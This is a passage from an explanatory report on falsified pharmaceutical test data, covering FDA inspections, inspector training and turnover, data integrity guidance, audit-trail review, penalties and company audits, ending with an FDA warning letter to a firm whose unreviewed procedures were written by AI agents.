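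The withdrawal rate suggests that a large share of the studies could not have passed a close inspection, whether because of fraud or carelessness, since a company confident in its data would have had little reason to give up a valuable application. News reports often went too far and treated the rate as the share of Chinese trial data that was fabricated. A company with genuine results but poor records also had good reason to withdraw, as did one that didn't think a minor generic was worth the cost of an inspection.

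### What only an inspection can show

Statistics can show that data are very unlikely to be genuine, but not who falsified them or how. In another of Ren's cases, the ratio changed sharply between two groups of volunteers. The FDA suspected that someone had swapped the products or samples, but this could have happened when volunteers took the drug, when staff drew the blood or when the laboratory analysed it. One swap might have been an accident.

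At Synchron, the investigators found a notebook that listed 14 of the 16 matching pairs. The company said the employee in charge of the freezers had used the list to track pre-dose samples that needed repeat tests. FDA checked the laboratory's records and found that 66 volunteers had needed such tests. The list included only 28, and for 13 of those the employee had never taken the samples out of the freezer. The explanation also did not account for the numbers being in pairs. FDA agreed that Synchron's official study records were complete, so checking them for gaps would not have exposed the substitution.

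Retesting blood samples can show how someone changed a result. FDA suspected that a CRO had substituted or manipulated samples from later volunteers in a study of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. FDA investigators collected 2,392 samples, and an agency laboratory measured them. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns of Bioanalytical Misconduct* (2025) reports that a comparison with the CRO's results suggested the CRO had altered the amount of plasma it used in each test, probably to lower the ratio for peak concentration.

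A study with no warning signs may still be falsified. If a laboratory dilutes a copied set of samples so that every concentration falls by 30 percent, no point will be within 20 percent of the original, so a program would have to compare the shapes of the curves to find the match. A contributor to another BEBAC forum discussion, *Questions about data manipulation*, adds that a clean result in one study doesn't show that the CRO didn't manipulate its other studies.

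Some frauds produce no false measurements. BEBAC lists CROs that gave volunteers only the reference product, much as generic companies had done in the 1980s. The curves are genuine, and the ratio is close to 1. An investigator could discover the switch only by finding out which tablets the volunteers took.

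## Training inspectors and keeping them

FDA can use a statistical screen or a tip to choose which laboratory to visit, but it still has to send someone who knows how to search the laboratory's computers. In 2005 many investigators relied on printouts. FDA had to add computer searches to their instructions and train them to do the searches, and it has had trouble keeping the people it trained.

### New instructions after Able

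Before the Able inspection, FDA had set up the Pharmaceutical Inspectorate, a group of specially trained drug investigators. In a curriculum for the group, FDA (2004) expected them to recognise when they needed to learn more about a topic and to know where to get training. But an investigator who thought a printout was the complete record would not have known there was anything to learn about the software behind it.

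After Able, FDA rewrote its programme for preapproval inspections and reissued it in 2010. According to McDowall, the new version set three objectives: to check that the plant was ready for commercial production, that it matched the company's application, and that the data were reliable. Because the data audit had its own objective, investigators didn't need a tip or a suspicion of their own to start one.

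McDowall writes that this version took effect only in May 2012, to give FDA time to train its investigators, and Spectroscopy's *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections* also dates the new approach to 2012. That date is doubtful. FDA's programmes used to carry both an implementation date and a completion date, which were 5 April 2005 and 1 October 2007 in the March revision of FDA's *Pre-Approval Inspections / Investigations* (2005). May 2012 would make sense as the completion date of a programme that began in 2010, but it would be a strange starting date, because FDA put both the 2005 revision and the latest one, from 2026, into effect within about six weeks.

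FDA took seven years after Able to put the new instructions into effect if McDowall is right, or about five if May 2012 was the completion date. The instructions had been in force for either eight months or more than two years when Baker opened the "MISC." folder at Kalyani in January 2013.

Some training began before the revision. In February 2009 FDA invited a consultant, Monica Cahilly, to teach compliance staff in its drug centre how to detect aberrant data. According to PDA's speaker biography, *Monica J. Cahilly, MS Green Mountain Quality Assurance*, Cahilly later trained FDA staff in data integrity investigations, along with staff from eleven other regulators and international bodies, including the regulators of Britain, China and Japan. The number of agencies that turned to Cahilly suggests that few people could teach the subject. Consultants like Cahilly also help companies respond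 to FDA's findings, so they know a laboratory's records from the inside. But because they have clients in the industry, a regulator can't leave all its training to them.

FDA was also training an unusual number of new investigators. Medtech Insight's *ORA busy training new investigators* reported in 2010 that the agency had hired more than 700 investigators for drugs, devices and other products since 2008, and that about 30 percent of its investigators were new. Michael Chappell, the acting head of FDA's field office, said this created "major training and mentoring challenges". The recruits had no habit of trusting paper records, but they also had little experience of what a normal plant looks like.

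Investigators then began to report many more data problems. FDAnews' *FDA Plans to Get Tough on Poor Data Integrity* reports that 8 of the 26 warning letters FDA sent to foreign manufacturers in fiscal year 2013 cited data integrity, compared with 12 of the first 13 in 2014. *PAI Inspections, Observations and Data Integrity*, by FDA official Ghosh (2017), presents a review of 181 foreign inspections from 2010 to 2015 that received the most serious classification, of which 141 (78 percent) involved data integrity issues.

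Training probably contributed to this, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much. As with the surprise visits in India, it may also have mattered which plants FDA inspected and which investigators it sent. FDA may also have started to describe familiar kinds of fault, such as late entries in a notebook, as data integrity problems. To isolate the effect of training, FDA would have to compare trained and untrained investigators at similar plants.

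About 55 percent of the data problems in Ghosh's review were in paper records and 45 percent in electronic ones. Investigators therefore had to learn to search computers while keeping their older skill of reading paper records.

### Learning from experienced inspectors

Ghosh showed drug companies how an investigator might catch someone changing a computer's clock. In one company's audit trail, 12 June 2013 appeared more than once, with later dates in between. In July, someone had set the clock back to 12 June and reprocessed the results so that they seemed to have passed that day.

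Anyone can understand this trick in a few minutes, but it is much harder for an investigator to spot it among thousands of entries in unfamiliar software, with only a few days at the plant and an interpreter who works for the company. New investigators learn to spot it mainly by accompanying experienced ones on inspections.

All FDA drug investigators start in a general pool based in the United States and inspect only American plants at first. FDA aims to have them inspecting those plants independently within 18 months, according to GAO. They typically need two to three years of experience before they can inspect a foreign plant independently. They must reach that stage before they can join the cadre that specialises in foreign inspections or take a post in FDA's offices in India or China.

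This kind of training takes up a lot of senior investigators' time. When a senior investigator takes a beginner to a plant, FDA uses two people for one inspection. The senior investigator also has to explain which files are worth opening and why, and check that the beginner's evidence supports the finding. FDA officials told GAO that experienced investigators complete inspections less efficiently because they are training newer staff, who can't yet do as many inspections.

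FDA can't easily fix this with more training. In focus groups, its employees asked for more hands-on training and more standardized on-the-job training. Since February 2022, beginners have been able to volunteer for foreign inspections alongside a senior investigator before they qualify to go alone. This may prepare them sooner, but it relies on the same senior staff, and officials said they had no money for more training resources.

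Regulators in different countries also train one another, largely through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which had 56 member authorities, including FDA, at the end of 2023. PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes a programme of joint visits in which three inspectors from different countries form a group for three years and take turns hosting, one year each. They compare their methods and write a joint report after each visit. Inspectors can learn about tricks that their own agency has not yet come across and see how colleagues would have handled the same plant.

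The pandemic interrupted much of this work. PIC/S suspended the joint visits and had only partly restarted them by 2023. Ireland's regulator ran a course in Dublin for new inspectors from 2011 to 2019, and PIC/S did not expect it to resume until 2025.

PIC/S also holds an annual seminar. In 2023, 129 inspectors from 46 agencies met in Bangkok for a programme that included ways to identify falsification and detect deception in conversation, and workshops on listening, questioning, interviewing and dealing with difficult behaviour. Investigators need these skills to find out who ordered an entry in an audit trail. The 2026 seminar, in Istanbul in November, was on "Digital Transformation in GMP", according to PIC/S.

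Inspectors can study between visits at an online academy that PIC/S decided to set up in 2014. PIC/S's *Inspection Excellence Through Harmonised Training* explains that inspectors and other regulators do most of the teaching and that only regulators have access. This keeps the material away from companies that might use it to hide things better. By the end of 2023, the academy had more than 1,550 items for over 1,500 inspectors. But PIC/S was still developing a common curriculum that would lead to a recognised certificate, and members' voluntary contributions did not cover the development costs. Each authority still decides what training its own inspectors need.

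The European Union also runs its own courses, which in 2025 included one day on inspecting quality control laboratories and two days on inspecting data integrity, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). European inspectors also went on joint training visits. A two-day course can explain what to look for but leaves little time to practise finding it.

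### Why investigators leave

From the start of fiscal year 2022 to June 2024, FDA hired 105 investigators into its general pool and lost 105. The pool has about 230 positions, and 37 were vacant in June 2024. Turnover was 22 percent in both 2022 and 2023, more than double the rate for FDA's field office as a whole.

As a result, many of the remaining investigators were inexperienced. GAO found that 36 percent of those in the general pool could not yet conduct foreign inspections independently. About 63 percent of FDA's drug investigators had joined within the previous five years.

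Of those who left the pool, about 61 percent moved to other FDA jobs, 29 percent left FDA and 10 percent retired. A former investigator who now reviews drug applications may still be good at spotting suspicious data, so FDA keeps part of the benefit of the training. But it loses someone who could search a laboratory or teach a beginner to do it.

These losses also make it harder to fill the specialist posts abroad, because the general pool supplies the candidates. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator positions in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. The general pool also carried out about 72 percent of FDA's foreign inspections in 2019.

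FDA officials said travel was the main reason investigators left. Investigators spend between a quarter and three-quarters of their time travelling. One left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for an inspection on Monday. Another told GAO about being assaulted on a foreign trip. ProPublica's *US FDA Layoffs Could Compromise Safety of Medications Made at Foreign Factories* (2025) reports that some investigators spend up to 15 weeks a year abroad and that some have described threats of violence from company managers.

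Paperwork adds to the strain, since an investigator who inspects three plants on a three-week trip may have to file the report on the first before the trip ends. Investigators may also get only two days' notice of a domestic inspection, which makes it hard to plan family life.

FDA has made the travel harder in one respect by relying more on European regulators to inspect plants in Europe. This saves American investigators from duplicating work, but it means a larger share of their remaining foreign trips is to India and China. According to FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, the agency accepted 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators in fiscal year 2025, of which 368 were of sites in the European Union and 24 were of sites in Britain.

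Pay is only part of the problem. At least 29 percent of the investigators who moved to other FDA centres got a raise, which averaged 30 percent. But at least 42 percent moved for the same salary, so they must have wanted something else, probably less travel. FDA has started moving investigators to a more generous pay system, which raised the maximum salary at each level by about 2 to 7 percent for the Washington area in January 2024. That may keep some people, but it is unlikely to make up for months away from home.

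FDA considered limiting how many weeks investigators spend abroad, or temporarily moving some of them to jobs without travel. It had not developed either idea into a plan, because both would reduce the number of inspections. GAO replied that the loss of experienced investigators was already reducing that number. GAO is probably right, but the agency would notice the drop in inspections immediately, while the benefit of better retention would take years to appear.

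### How turnover affects experience

A simple model shows why steady hiring does not produce an experienced workforce if turnover is high. Suppose that the number of investigators stays constant, that a beginner immediately replaces anyone who leaves, and that investigators leave at the same annual rate, *a*, however long they have worked there. Each year the agency hires a number of beginners equal to *a* times the size of the workforce. After *t* years, a share e^(−*at*) of those hired at any one time will still be there, where e is about 2.718. Adding up everyone hired in the last *T* years gives the share of the workforce with less than *T* years' service:

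> ∫₀ᵀ *a* e^(−*at*) d*t* = 1 − e^(−*aT*)

With turnover of 22 percent, *a* is 0.22. The share with less than two years' service is 1 − e^(−0.44), or 36 percent, and the share with less than five years' is 1 − e^(−1.1), or 67 percent. These results are close to the 36 and 63 percent in GAO's report.

| Annual turnover | Under 18 months | Under 2 years | Under 3 years | Under 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
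| 11% | 15% | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| 17% | 23% | 29% | 40% | 57% |
| 22% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 67% |

The match may be partly luck. GAO's 36 percent refers to investigators who were not ready to do foreign inspections independently. Becoming ready usually takes two to three years, and if everyone needed three, the model would give 48 percent. Turnover also varied. It was 13 percent in the first nine months of fiscal year 2024, or about 17 percent a year. The five-year figure depends partly on hiring before 2022, and the 63 percent includes investigators in the foreign cadre and foreign offices, who have more experience than the general pool.

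The model's assumptions are also too simple. Real agencies take time to fill vacancies, and some recruits arrive with experience. The chance of leaving probably changes with length of service, since some beginners soon find they dislike the travel, while inspectors who have tolerated it for ten years may be likely to stay. The model is therefore better for comparing turnover rates than for predicting the exact makeup of FDA's workforce.

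Suppose an agency has 200 investigators, beginners cannot work independently for 18 months, and each beginner takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. At 22 percent turnover, the agency would have about 56 beginners, and training them would take the time of 11 experienced investigators, leaving the inspection capacity of about 133 fully trained people. At 11 percent turnover, there would be only 30 beginners, and capacity would rise to about 163, or 23 percent more with no additional positions. This overstates the gain somewhat, because beginners do some useful work on inspections.

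Hiring more people initially leaves experienced investigators with less time for inspections. If the agency added 50 beginners at once, training them would take up the time of another 10 experienced investigators until the recruits could work independently. FDA officials told GAO that more investigators could help in the future, but that they would need time and more senior investigators to train them.

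### Staffing since the 2025 layoffs

FDA lost about 3,500 employees in the layoffs of April 2025. The cuts spared investigators but included some of the staff who booked their travel and found translators, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Drug Inspections Post–Workforce Reductions*. CBS News' *FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs* reported that the inspections office lost about 170 workers and that senior officials planned to cut back on routine inspections. FDA later rehired some of the travel staff, but investigators told ProPublica that the continuing strain had exhausted them.

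RAPS reported that FDA had also lost senior leaders from its inspections office, apparently including Alonza Cruse, who had long directed its drug quality operations. The drug centre, which decides which plants need routine inspections, lost a net 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, after gaining a net 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*).

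The number of investigators hardly changed between June 2024 and October 2025. GAO's figures imply that there were about 211 in the general pool and the foreign cadre in June 2024. A presentation by Sweeney (2025) for FDA gives a preliminary count of 210 drug investigators on 21 October 2025, including 20 in the foreign cadre. The two counts may not cover the same staff, and neither shows whether beginners replaced experienced investigators. If turnover were still 22 percent, FDA would have to replace about 46 of the 210 every year.

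Despite the layoffs, FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2025, up from 972 the year before, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. This was close to the pre-pandemic level, which FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts at more than 1,300 in fiscal year 2019. But almost all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546.

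One likely reason is that many of the investigators hired since 2022 could by then inspect American plants on their own, but not yet foreign ones. FDA had also planned shorter inspections of some low-risk plants in fiscal year 2024, and more of these would raise the total without more staff. The total may also be higher because this was the first of these reports to include makers of medical gases, nearly all of them American. The total doesn't show how many investigators searched a laboratory's computer, or how well they did it.

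Far fewer inspections were specifically for drug applications. FDA's annual report to Congress lists 156 of these in fiscal year 2025, including 35 in India and 36 in China. They are especially important for detecting falsification because they include the data integrity audit. EMA reports that since 1 October 2025, European regulators have been able to rely on FDA's inspections in countries outside the United States and the European Union. This avoids duplicate visits, but if an inexperienced FDA investigator misses a false record, European regulators may not send anyone to check.

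FDA is trying to use its investigators more efficiently. In June 2025 it launched an internal AI assistant called Elsa, which it said staff were already using to identify high-priority inspection targets. In 2026 it revised its preapproval programme to decide faster whether an inspection is necessary and to make inspections more efficient. Both changes could save time and avoid some unnecessary trips, but they don't give a beginner the experience to inspect a laboratory in India or China alone.

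Two FDA inspectors told ProPublica that the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced investigators. If recruits left at 22 percent a year, FDA would have to hire about 155 at once to have 100 left after two years. By the model's estimate, only about 135 of FDA's current 210 investigators have at least two years' service, so each would have, on average, more than one additional beginner to train.

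## Guidance, penalties and companies' own checks

At a rough estimate, FDA investigators spend a day or two a year at the average drug plant. The agency made 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2025. If each lasted five days, they took about 6,200 days in total, spread over the roughly 4,200 plants on FDA's 2019 list. Laboratories produce test results all year, so their own companies have to do most of the checking. After the Able case, regulators told companies to review their electronic records for signs of falsification, and the threat of penalties gave companies a reason to pay for the work.

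### Guidance since 2005

Most of the written guidance appeared long after the Able inspection. In this table, the lag is the number of calendar years since 2005. The dates for the WHO, PIC/S and 2011 EU documents come from McDowall.

| Date | Document | Main addition | Status in December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | EU rules on documentation (Chapter 4) and computerised systems (Annex 11) | Companies should consider audit trails according to risk | In force, under revision | 6 years |
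| January 2015, revised in March | MHRA guidance on manufacturing | Control of access and blank forms; raw data for staff who check results | Withdrawn | 10 years |
| 2016 | WHO guidance | Detailed explanation of ALCOA, covering trials as well as manufacturing | Updated in 2021 | 11 years |
| April 2016 | FDA draft | How existing US rules apply to computer records | Final version issued in 2018 | 11 years |
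| March 2018 | MHRA guidance | Wider scope, including clinical trials and distribution | Current, but an OECD document takes precedence for some laboratory studies | 13 years |
| December 2018 | FDA final guidance | Audit trail review as often as data review; a role for senior management | Current | 13 years |
| 2021 | WHO update | Revision of the 2016 guidance | Current | 16 years |
| 2021 | PIC/S guidance | Shared expectations for manufacturing and distribution, including review of electronic records | Current | 16 years |
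| July 2025 | EU drafts of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 | Compulsory audit trails that nobody can switch off unnoticed | Not final | 20 years |

MHRA's *Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance* (2015) recommended attaching printers to equipment such as balances. The printouts would provide the separate record needed to expose a false sample weight.

Despite these lags, companies were responsible for their computer records before 2015, because FDA's guidance mainly explains regulations that already existed and that the agency had been enforcing. In *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance*, the consultant Barbara Unger writes that FDA had pursued data integrity since the early 2000s but was late to publish guidance. In an earlier article for Redica, she points to a warning letter from 2000 to the American company Schein Pharmaceuticals, where unauthorised users could edit laboratory data. She argues that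 companies repeatedly missed public warnings.

That is a fair criticism of large companies, which employ people to follow what regulators do. Able posted its Form 483 on its website, according to McDowall. But a small company might have read the form and still not known how to set up its software or which log entries to check.

Consultation accounts for some of the delay. On publishing its 2018 guidance, MHRA explained that it had needed extra time to review more than 1,300 comments (MHRA, 2018). The EU revision has taken longer. In November 2022, the European Medicines Agency announced plans to rewrite Annex 11 because the 2011 text was out of date, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

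The resulting draft is 19 pages long, while the current Annex 11 is 5, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025). ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* sets out the main changes. Any system that controls a process or manages data would need an audit trail. The software would have to require a reason whenever someone changed data, and log any attempt to disable the audit trail. Managers would have to check regularly who had access to what.

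The drafts are behind schedule. EMA's inspectors had planned to send the European Commission a final Chapter 4 in the first quarter of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the fourth quarter as the target for Chapter 4, Annex 11 and a new annex on AI. In April the drafting group still had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review in detail, according to Paris's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). The drafts were still unfinished on 25 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*.

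### Which logs to read

FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at the crossings-out on a paper record. The person who reviews a test result should also review the changes to its data at the same time. If the regulations set a time for reviewing the data, such as before a batch is released, the reviewer has to check the audit trail then too. Otherwise, the company decides how often to check the audit trail, based on how important the data are, what controls are already in place and how an unnoticed change could affect the product.

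Combined with MHRA's advice, this leads to a division of work roughly like this:

| Log | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to results, sample weights or integration | A second analyst and the quality unit | With the test record, before release |
| Changes to production records | A supervisor or other checker, and the quality unit | After each significant step, and before release |
| Instrument status, communications and alerts | Someone the company chooses | As often as its risk assessment requires |
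| Requests for IT staff to change data after review | An auditor | During periodic audits |
| Every login and keystroke | Nobody, as a routine | During an investigation, if necessary |

Reading every log entry would take too long. Suppose a laboratory has 20 chromatographs, each making 40 injections a day, and each injection leaves ten log entries. At five seconds an entry, one person would need 11 hours to read that day's 8,000 entries. Almost all of them would be routine, so the reader would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

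A better method is the exception report described in MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). The company decides in advance what counts as abnormal, and a tested search tool finds those entries for a reviewer. In the toy laboratory, the tool might pick out injections with a changed weight, a hand-drawn baseline, an unexplained repeat or an early stop. If these made up 3 percent of the day's 800 injections, the reviewer would have 24 to examine, which would take two hours at five minutes each.

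An exception report, like an investigator's filter, misses whatever nobody thought to look for, and a manager who wants to hide something can have the criteria changed. MHRA therefore wants companies to lock these reports against changes. It also wants periodic audits that go beyond individual results, such as checking whether IT staff have altered data after the review. People with a direct interest in the data should not have administrator rights, which might let them delete files or change the system's settings.

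MHRA doesn't expect companies to take a "forensic approach" to routine checking, which is sensible because most results are honest and companies have other safety work to do. But a company's daily reviewers usually examine records less closely than an investigator like Baker would, so the periodic audits have to catch what the reviewers miss.

MHRA and FDA differ on how much freedom companies should have in reviewing audit trails. MHRA lets companies use a risk assessment to decide whether routine review includes the audit trail. MHRA (2019) told organisations running clinical trials that its inspectors did not expect a generic procedure for this decision, because it depends on the trial. FDA allows less choice because many important records need review before a batch is released.

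Industry lawyers objected to FDA's approach. FDA Law Blog's *New Data Integrity Guidance Imposes Significant Burdens* (2018) singled out the guidance's answer on how often to review audit trails and argued that the agency was regulating by guidance while claiming not to. The lawyers have a point, because the guidance is officially non-binding, but a company that ignores it may get a warning letter for breaking the regulations behind it. FDA had also revised that answer extensively after the 2016 draft, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*. But if companies could release batches without reviewing changes to the electronic record, their quality units could easily approve false results, as Able's did.

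### What a company stands to lose

Import alerts and stalled applications gave companies strong financial reasons to improve their checks. Wockhardt's American sales were "severely diminished" after FDA placed two of its Indian plants on import alert in 2013, according to Unger's article for Redica. Cetero Research, an American company that ran bioequivalence studies, went out of business after FDA questioned its data in 2011.

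Congress also made it riskier to obstruct investigators. Since 2012 a drug has counted as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, even if the company's records are sound. FDA first used this power in its 2013 warning letters to Fresenius Kabi and Wockhardt. McDowall describes another case of obstruction, in which a quality control manager told employees to stand shoulder to shoulder so that an investigator couldn't reach part of the laboratory.

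Consent decrees can set financial penalties for future falsification. Under Ranbaxy's 2012 decree, according to McDowall, a falsified application would cost the company $3 million per data set, up to $30 million, and FDA would never approve that application. But a decree doesn't guarantee compliance. Sun Pharma took on Ranbaxy's decree when it later bought the company, and McDowall, who mistakenly says Sun signed the decree, writes that Sun violated it in 2023.

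Whether such penalties deter a company depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a failed batch is worth $300,000 and an import alert would cost the plant $60 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would expect to gain by hiding the failure if it thought the chance of this leading to an import alert was below 0.5 percent (300,000 ÷ 60,000,000). When inspectors read only paper, a dishonest manager could reasonably have believed the chance was that low. Better inspections therefore make existing penalties more effective, while increasing a penalty has little effect if companies don't expect to be caught.

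An analyst's incentives differ from the company's. An import alert would hurt the company in a few years, but an analyst who reports a failure may be in trouble with a supervisor the same day. Penalties for individuals could change this, but they have often been light or late, as they were at Able. In 2013, a British court sent a scientist to prison for three months for falsifying drug test results.

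Severe penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it may have to disclose anything it finds. MHRA expects companies to report significant data integrity incidents. FDA says they must fully investigate any suspected falsification within their formal quality system, however they learned of it, and an informal conversation with the analyst is not enough. These rules make it harder to suppress a tip, but they depend on managers following them.

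### What companies built

Companies seem to have had much the same training problem as FDA. They needed staff who could read a chromatography database as well as a signed printout. Under FDA's guidance, normal staff training includes how to prevent and detect data integrity problems. But twenty years after Able, McDowall still found that quality assurance staff in many organisations had minimal expertise in reviewing electronic records and were content with signed paper.

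Trade and scientific bodies wrote manuals to help companies. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering published a guide to records and data integrity in 2017 and others in 2018 and 2020. The Parenteral Drug Association issued a technical report on laboratories in 2018. The 2017 guide gave companies detailed advice from their own industry more than a year before FDA issued its final guidance.

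Regulators also pushed companies to replace or upgrade their software. FDA expects a chromatography system to save data after each injection, even an aborted one, so that an analyst can't stop a run that is going badly and leave no record of it. MHRA wants individual user accounts even if the company has to buy more licences. These changes are useful because they remove easy opportunities to falsify records, whatever the user's attitude.

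Replacing old equipment took longer than regulators had hoped. MHRA had set a deadline of the end of 2017 for companies to have systems with audit trails. In its 2018 guidance, it asked for evidence that companies were working towards upgrades, as Concept Heidelberg's *Neuer MHRA "GxP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions" veröffentlicht* reported. Until then, a company could use logbooks or other controls if it could show that they worked. This allowance was probably unavoidable for plants full of old instruments, but it let some laboratories keep systems on which falsification was easy to hide.

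Large companies have gone furthest in organising the work. Staff at the Swiss company Roche told Pharmaceutical Online that departments such as manufacturing and quality control are accountable for their own data, while a central data office sets common standards. Roche aims to follow data from one system to the next, because controls on a single instrument can't protect a result after it leaves that instrument. A small manufacturer probably can't afford a central data office and may depend on consultants instead.

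### Auditors paid by the company

FDA suggests that a company with data integrity problems might hire a third-party auditor, and Ranbaxy's decree required independent audits. In CPHI Online's *Tackling pharma’s data integrity challenge*, LaToya Lee of Clarkston Consulting also recommends that companies consider an outside assessment. Lee may well be right, but consultancies earn money from these assessments.

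An outside auditor has some advantages over an FDA investigator. The auditor may know the laboratory's software well and can stay for months, long enough to open perhaps 300 records where an investigator might manage 30. Auditors can also talk to employees who would be afraid to speak to a government official.

But the company chooses the auditor, sets the scope and decides whether to hire the same firm again. It may send the auditor to a well-run laboratory or leave out an instrument it has just retired. The auditor can learn little about the plant from the 300 records if managers picked them. Auditors who find a lot of falsification may lose the next contract, although they may lose credibility with FDA if they miss it.

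A company's own checks can hide problems as well as reveal them. Wockhardt used an internal audit to delete data, while Fresenius Kabi's investigation led it to disown years of results from Kalyani. FDA had already found the trial injections there, so the company had little to gain by denying them. Drug companies' audits of Synchron and Panexcell found nothing wrong, and it is not clear whether the auditors were reluctant to report fraud or didn't know how to detect it.

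A company's quality unit has a similar conflict, because its staff work for the same executives who want to sell the batch. At Able, the vice president in charge of quality directed the falsification. Requiring the quality unit to review audit trails does not protect against fraud in which the unit takes part.

FDA can reduce the conflict without paying for the audit. It can ask to approve the auditor and the scope, and to receive the report at the same time as the company. It can also ask how many records the laboratory made and how many the auditor opened, as it did with Wockhardt. An investigator can then reopen a random sample of the records the auditor passed. If the auditor missed obvious problems in the sample, FDA has good reason to distrust the rest of the report.

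### Did falsification fall?

McDowall asked in 2025 what laboratories had learned in the 20 years since Able, and answered "very little". In the same article, he wrote that many companies, particularly larger ones, had closed the gaps in their compliance and that their quality staff had the problem under control. The two judgements seem to be about different companies, because he thinks honest companies have improved while dishonest ones have switched from obvious falsification to subtler methods. McDowall is a consultant and columnist who has written about falsification since 2007. He knows the methods well but has not surveyed how common they are.

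In 2024, Yasamin Ameri, a compliance officer at FDA, told a conference that data integrity was the biggest issue the agency's investigators identified (Craven, 2024, *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections*). Ameri's examples included weak access controls and missing audit trails, which make falsification easier but don't show that anyone falsified a result.

The companies receiving warning letters had also changed. By May 2024, FDA had issued 60 letters about drug manufacturing that year. About 53 concerned over-the-counter products, five active ingredients and only two prescription drugs. About 35 percent followed a plant's first surveillance inspection, so many of these companies were new to FDA's investigators. Their problems are little evidence of whether the generic drug makers caught a decade earlier had improved.

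Counts of warning letters don't form a clear trend:

| Period | Warning letters counted | Letters citing data integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2013 | 26, to foreign manufacturers | 8 (31%) |
| Early fiscal year 2014 | 13, to foreign manufacturers | 12 (92%) |
| 2016 | 75 | About 32 (43%) |
| 2024, to May | 60 | Not reported |

The first two rows are the FDAnews figures, and the third is a count by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by CPHI Online. The fall in the share from 92 percent in 2014 to 43 percent in 2016 does not establish that companies improved, because the 2014 figure covers only 13 letters, all to foreign companies, and the two counts may not use the same definition of a data integrity problem.

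Counts of data integrity violations depend heavily on the definition, which can include a shared password, a late notebook entry and an invented test result. McDowall sorts cases into "Bad", such as shared user accounts, and "Ugly", such as shredded records. Deloitte's figure of 43 percent is the share of letters with integrity violations of any kind, so it isn't a rate of fraud. Companies that sell data integrity services have little reason to correct people who read it as one.

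Even with a fixed definition, the number of citations would depend on how well investigators detected falsification. Suppose 20 of every 100 inspected plants falsify data and investigators catch a quarter of them, so FDA cites five. Ten years later, only ten in 100 do, but better-trained investigators catch 60 percent of them, so citations rise from five to six even though falsification has halved.

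FDA did look harder. When it published its final guidance in December 2018, its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that data integrity was an area "we've focused new attention on in recent years", as quoted in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Takes Steps to Improve Oversight of Data Integrity*. Some of the rise in citations after 2013 must reflect this attention. Citations could also fall while falsification increased, for example if FDA lost its best investigators.

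Larger companies probably falsify less than they did in 2005, because they have more to lose and their newer software makes several of Able's tricks much harder to hide. But no available count proves this, and large companies may also be better at concealment. There is little sign that the problem has gone away among smaller companies. RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* describes an over-the-counter drugmaker that submitted the false records to FDA.

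## Records and errors in AI-generated work

In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The owner had told investigators that AI agents wrote the company's drug specifications, procedures and master production records. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company's quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents.

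Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs that meet specifications. The owner said she hadn't known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

The FDA's warning letter about herpes products was the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. Hubmayr writes in *What You’re Not Told by AI* that no earlier letter had a section on the misuse of AI in drug manufacturing.

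FDA cited Purolea under the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures. It did not accuse the company of falsification. These documents set out what should happen in a factory, so a bad one is a mistake rather than a false account of what workers did. The owner also told investigators that she had used AI. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent writes or recommends.

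Besides the problems with AI, investigators found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thinks FDA objected to the lack of review and not to the use of AI. Richardson also called the documents "completely inaccurate", but the published letter doesn't identify a specific error in any of them.

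A signature from the quality unit would not have helped much if the person signing knew as little as the owner did. The missing validation left no gap in the paperwork, so only someone who knew the rule would have noticed the omission. Hubmayr adds that people check a document less carefully when it looks complete and professional.

FDA did not ask Purolea which model it had used or what it had told the model to do. That is reasonable for a procedure, which a qualified person can judge by reading it. A data analysis is harder to judge by reading, because a reader usually can't tell from the result how the agent reached it or what else it tried.

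### Europe's draft rules on AI

In July 2025, European regulators proposed a stricter approach in draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP rules. The draft covers AI models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots and most agents, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies could use it for other work if qualified people checked the output.

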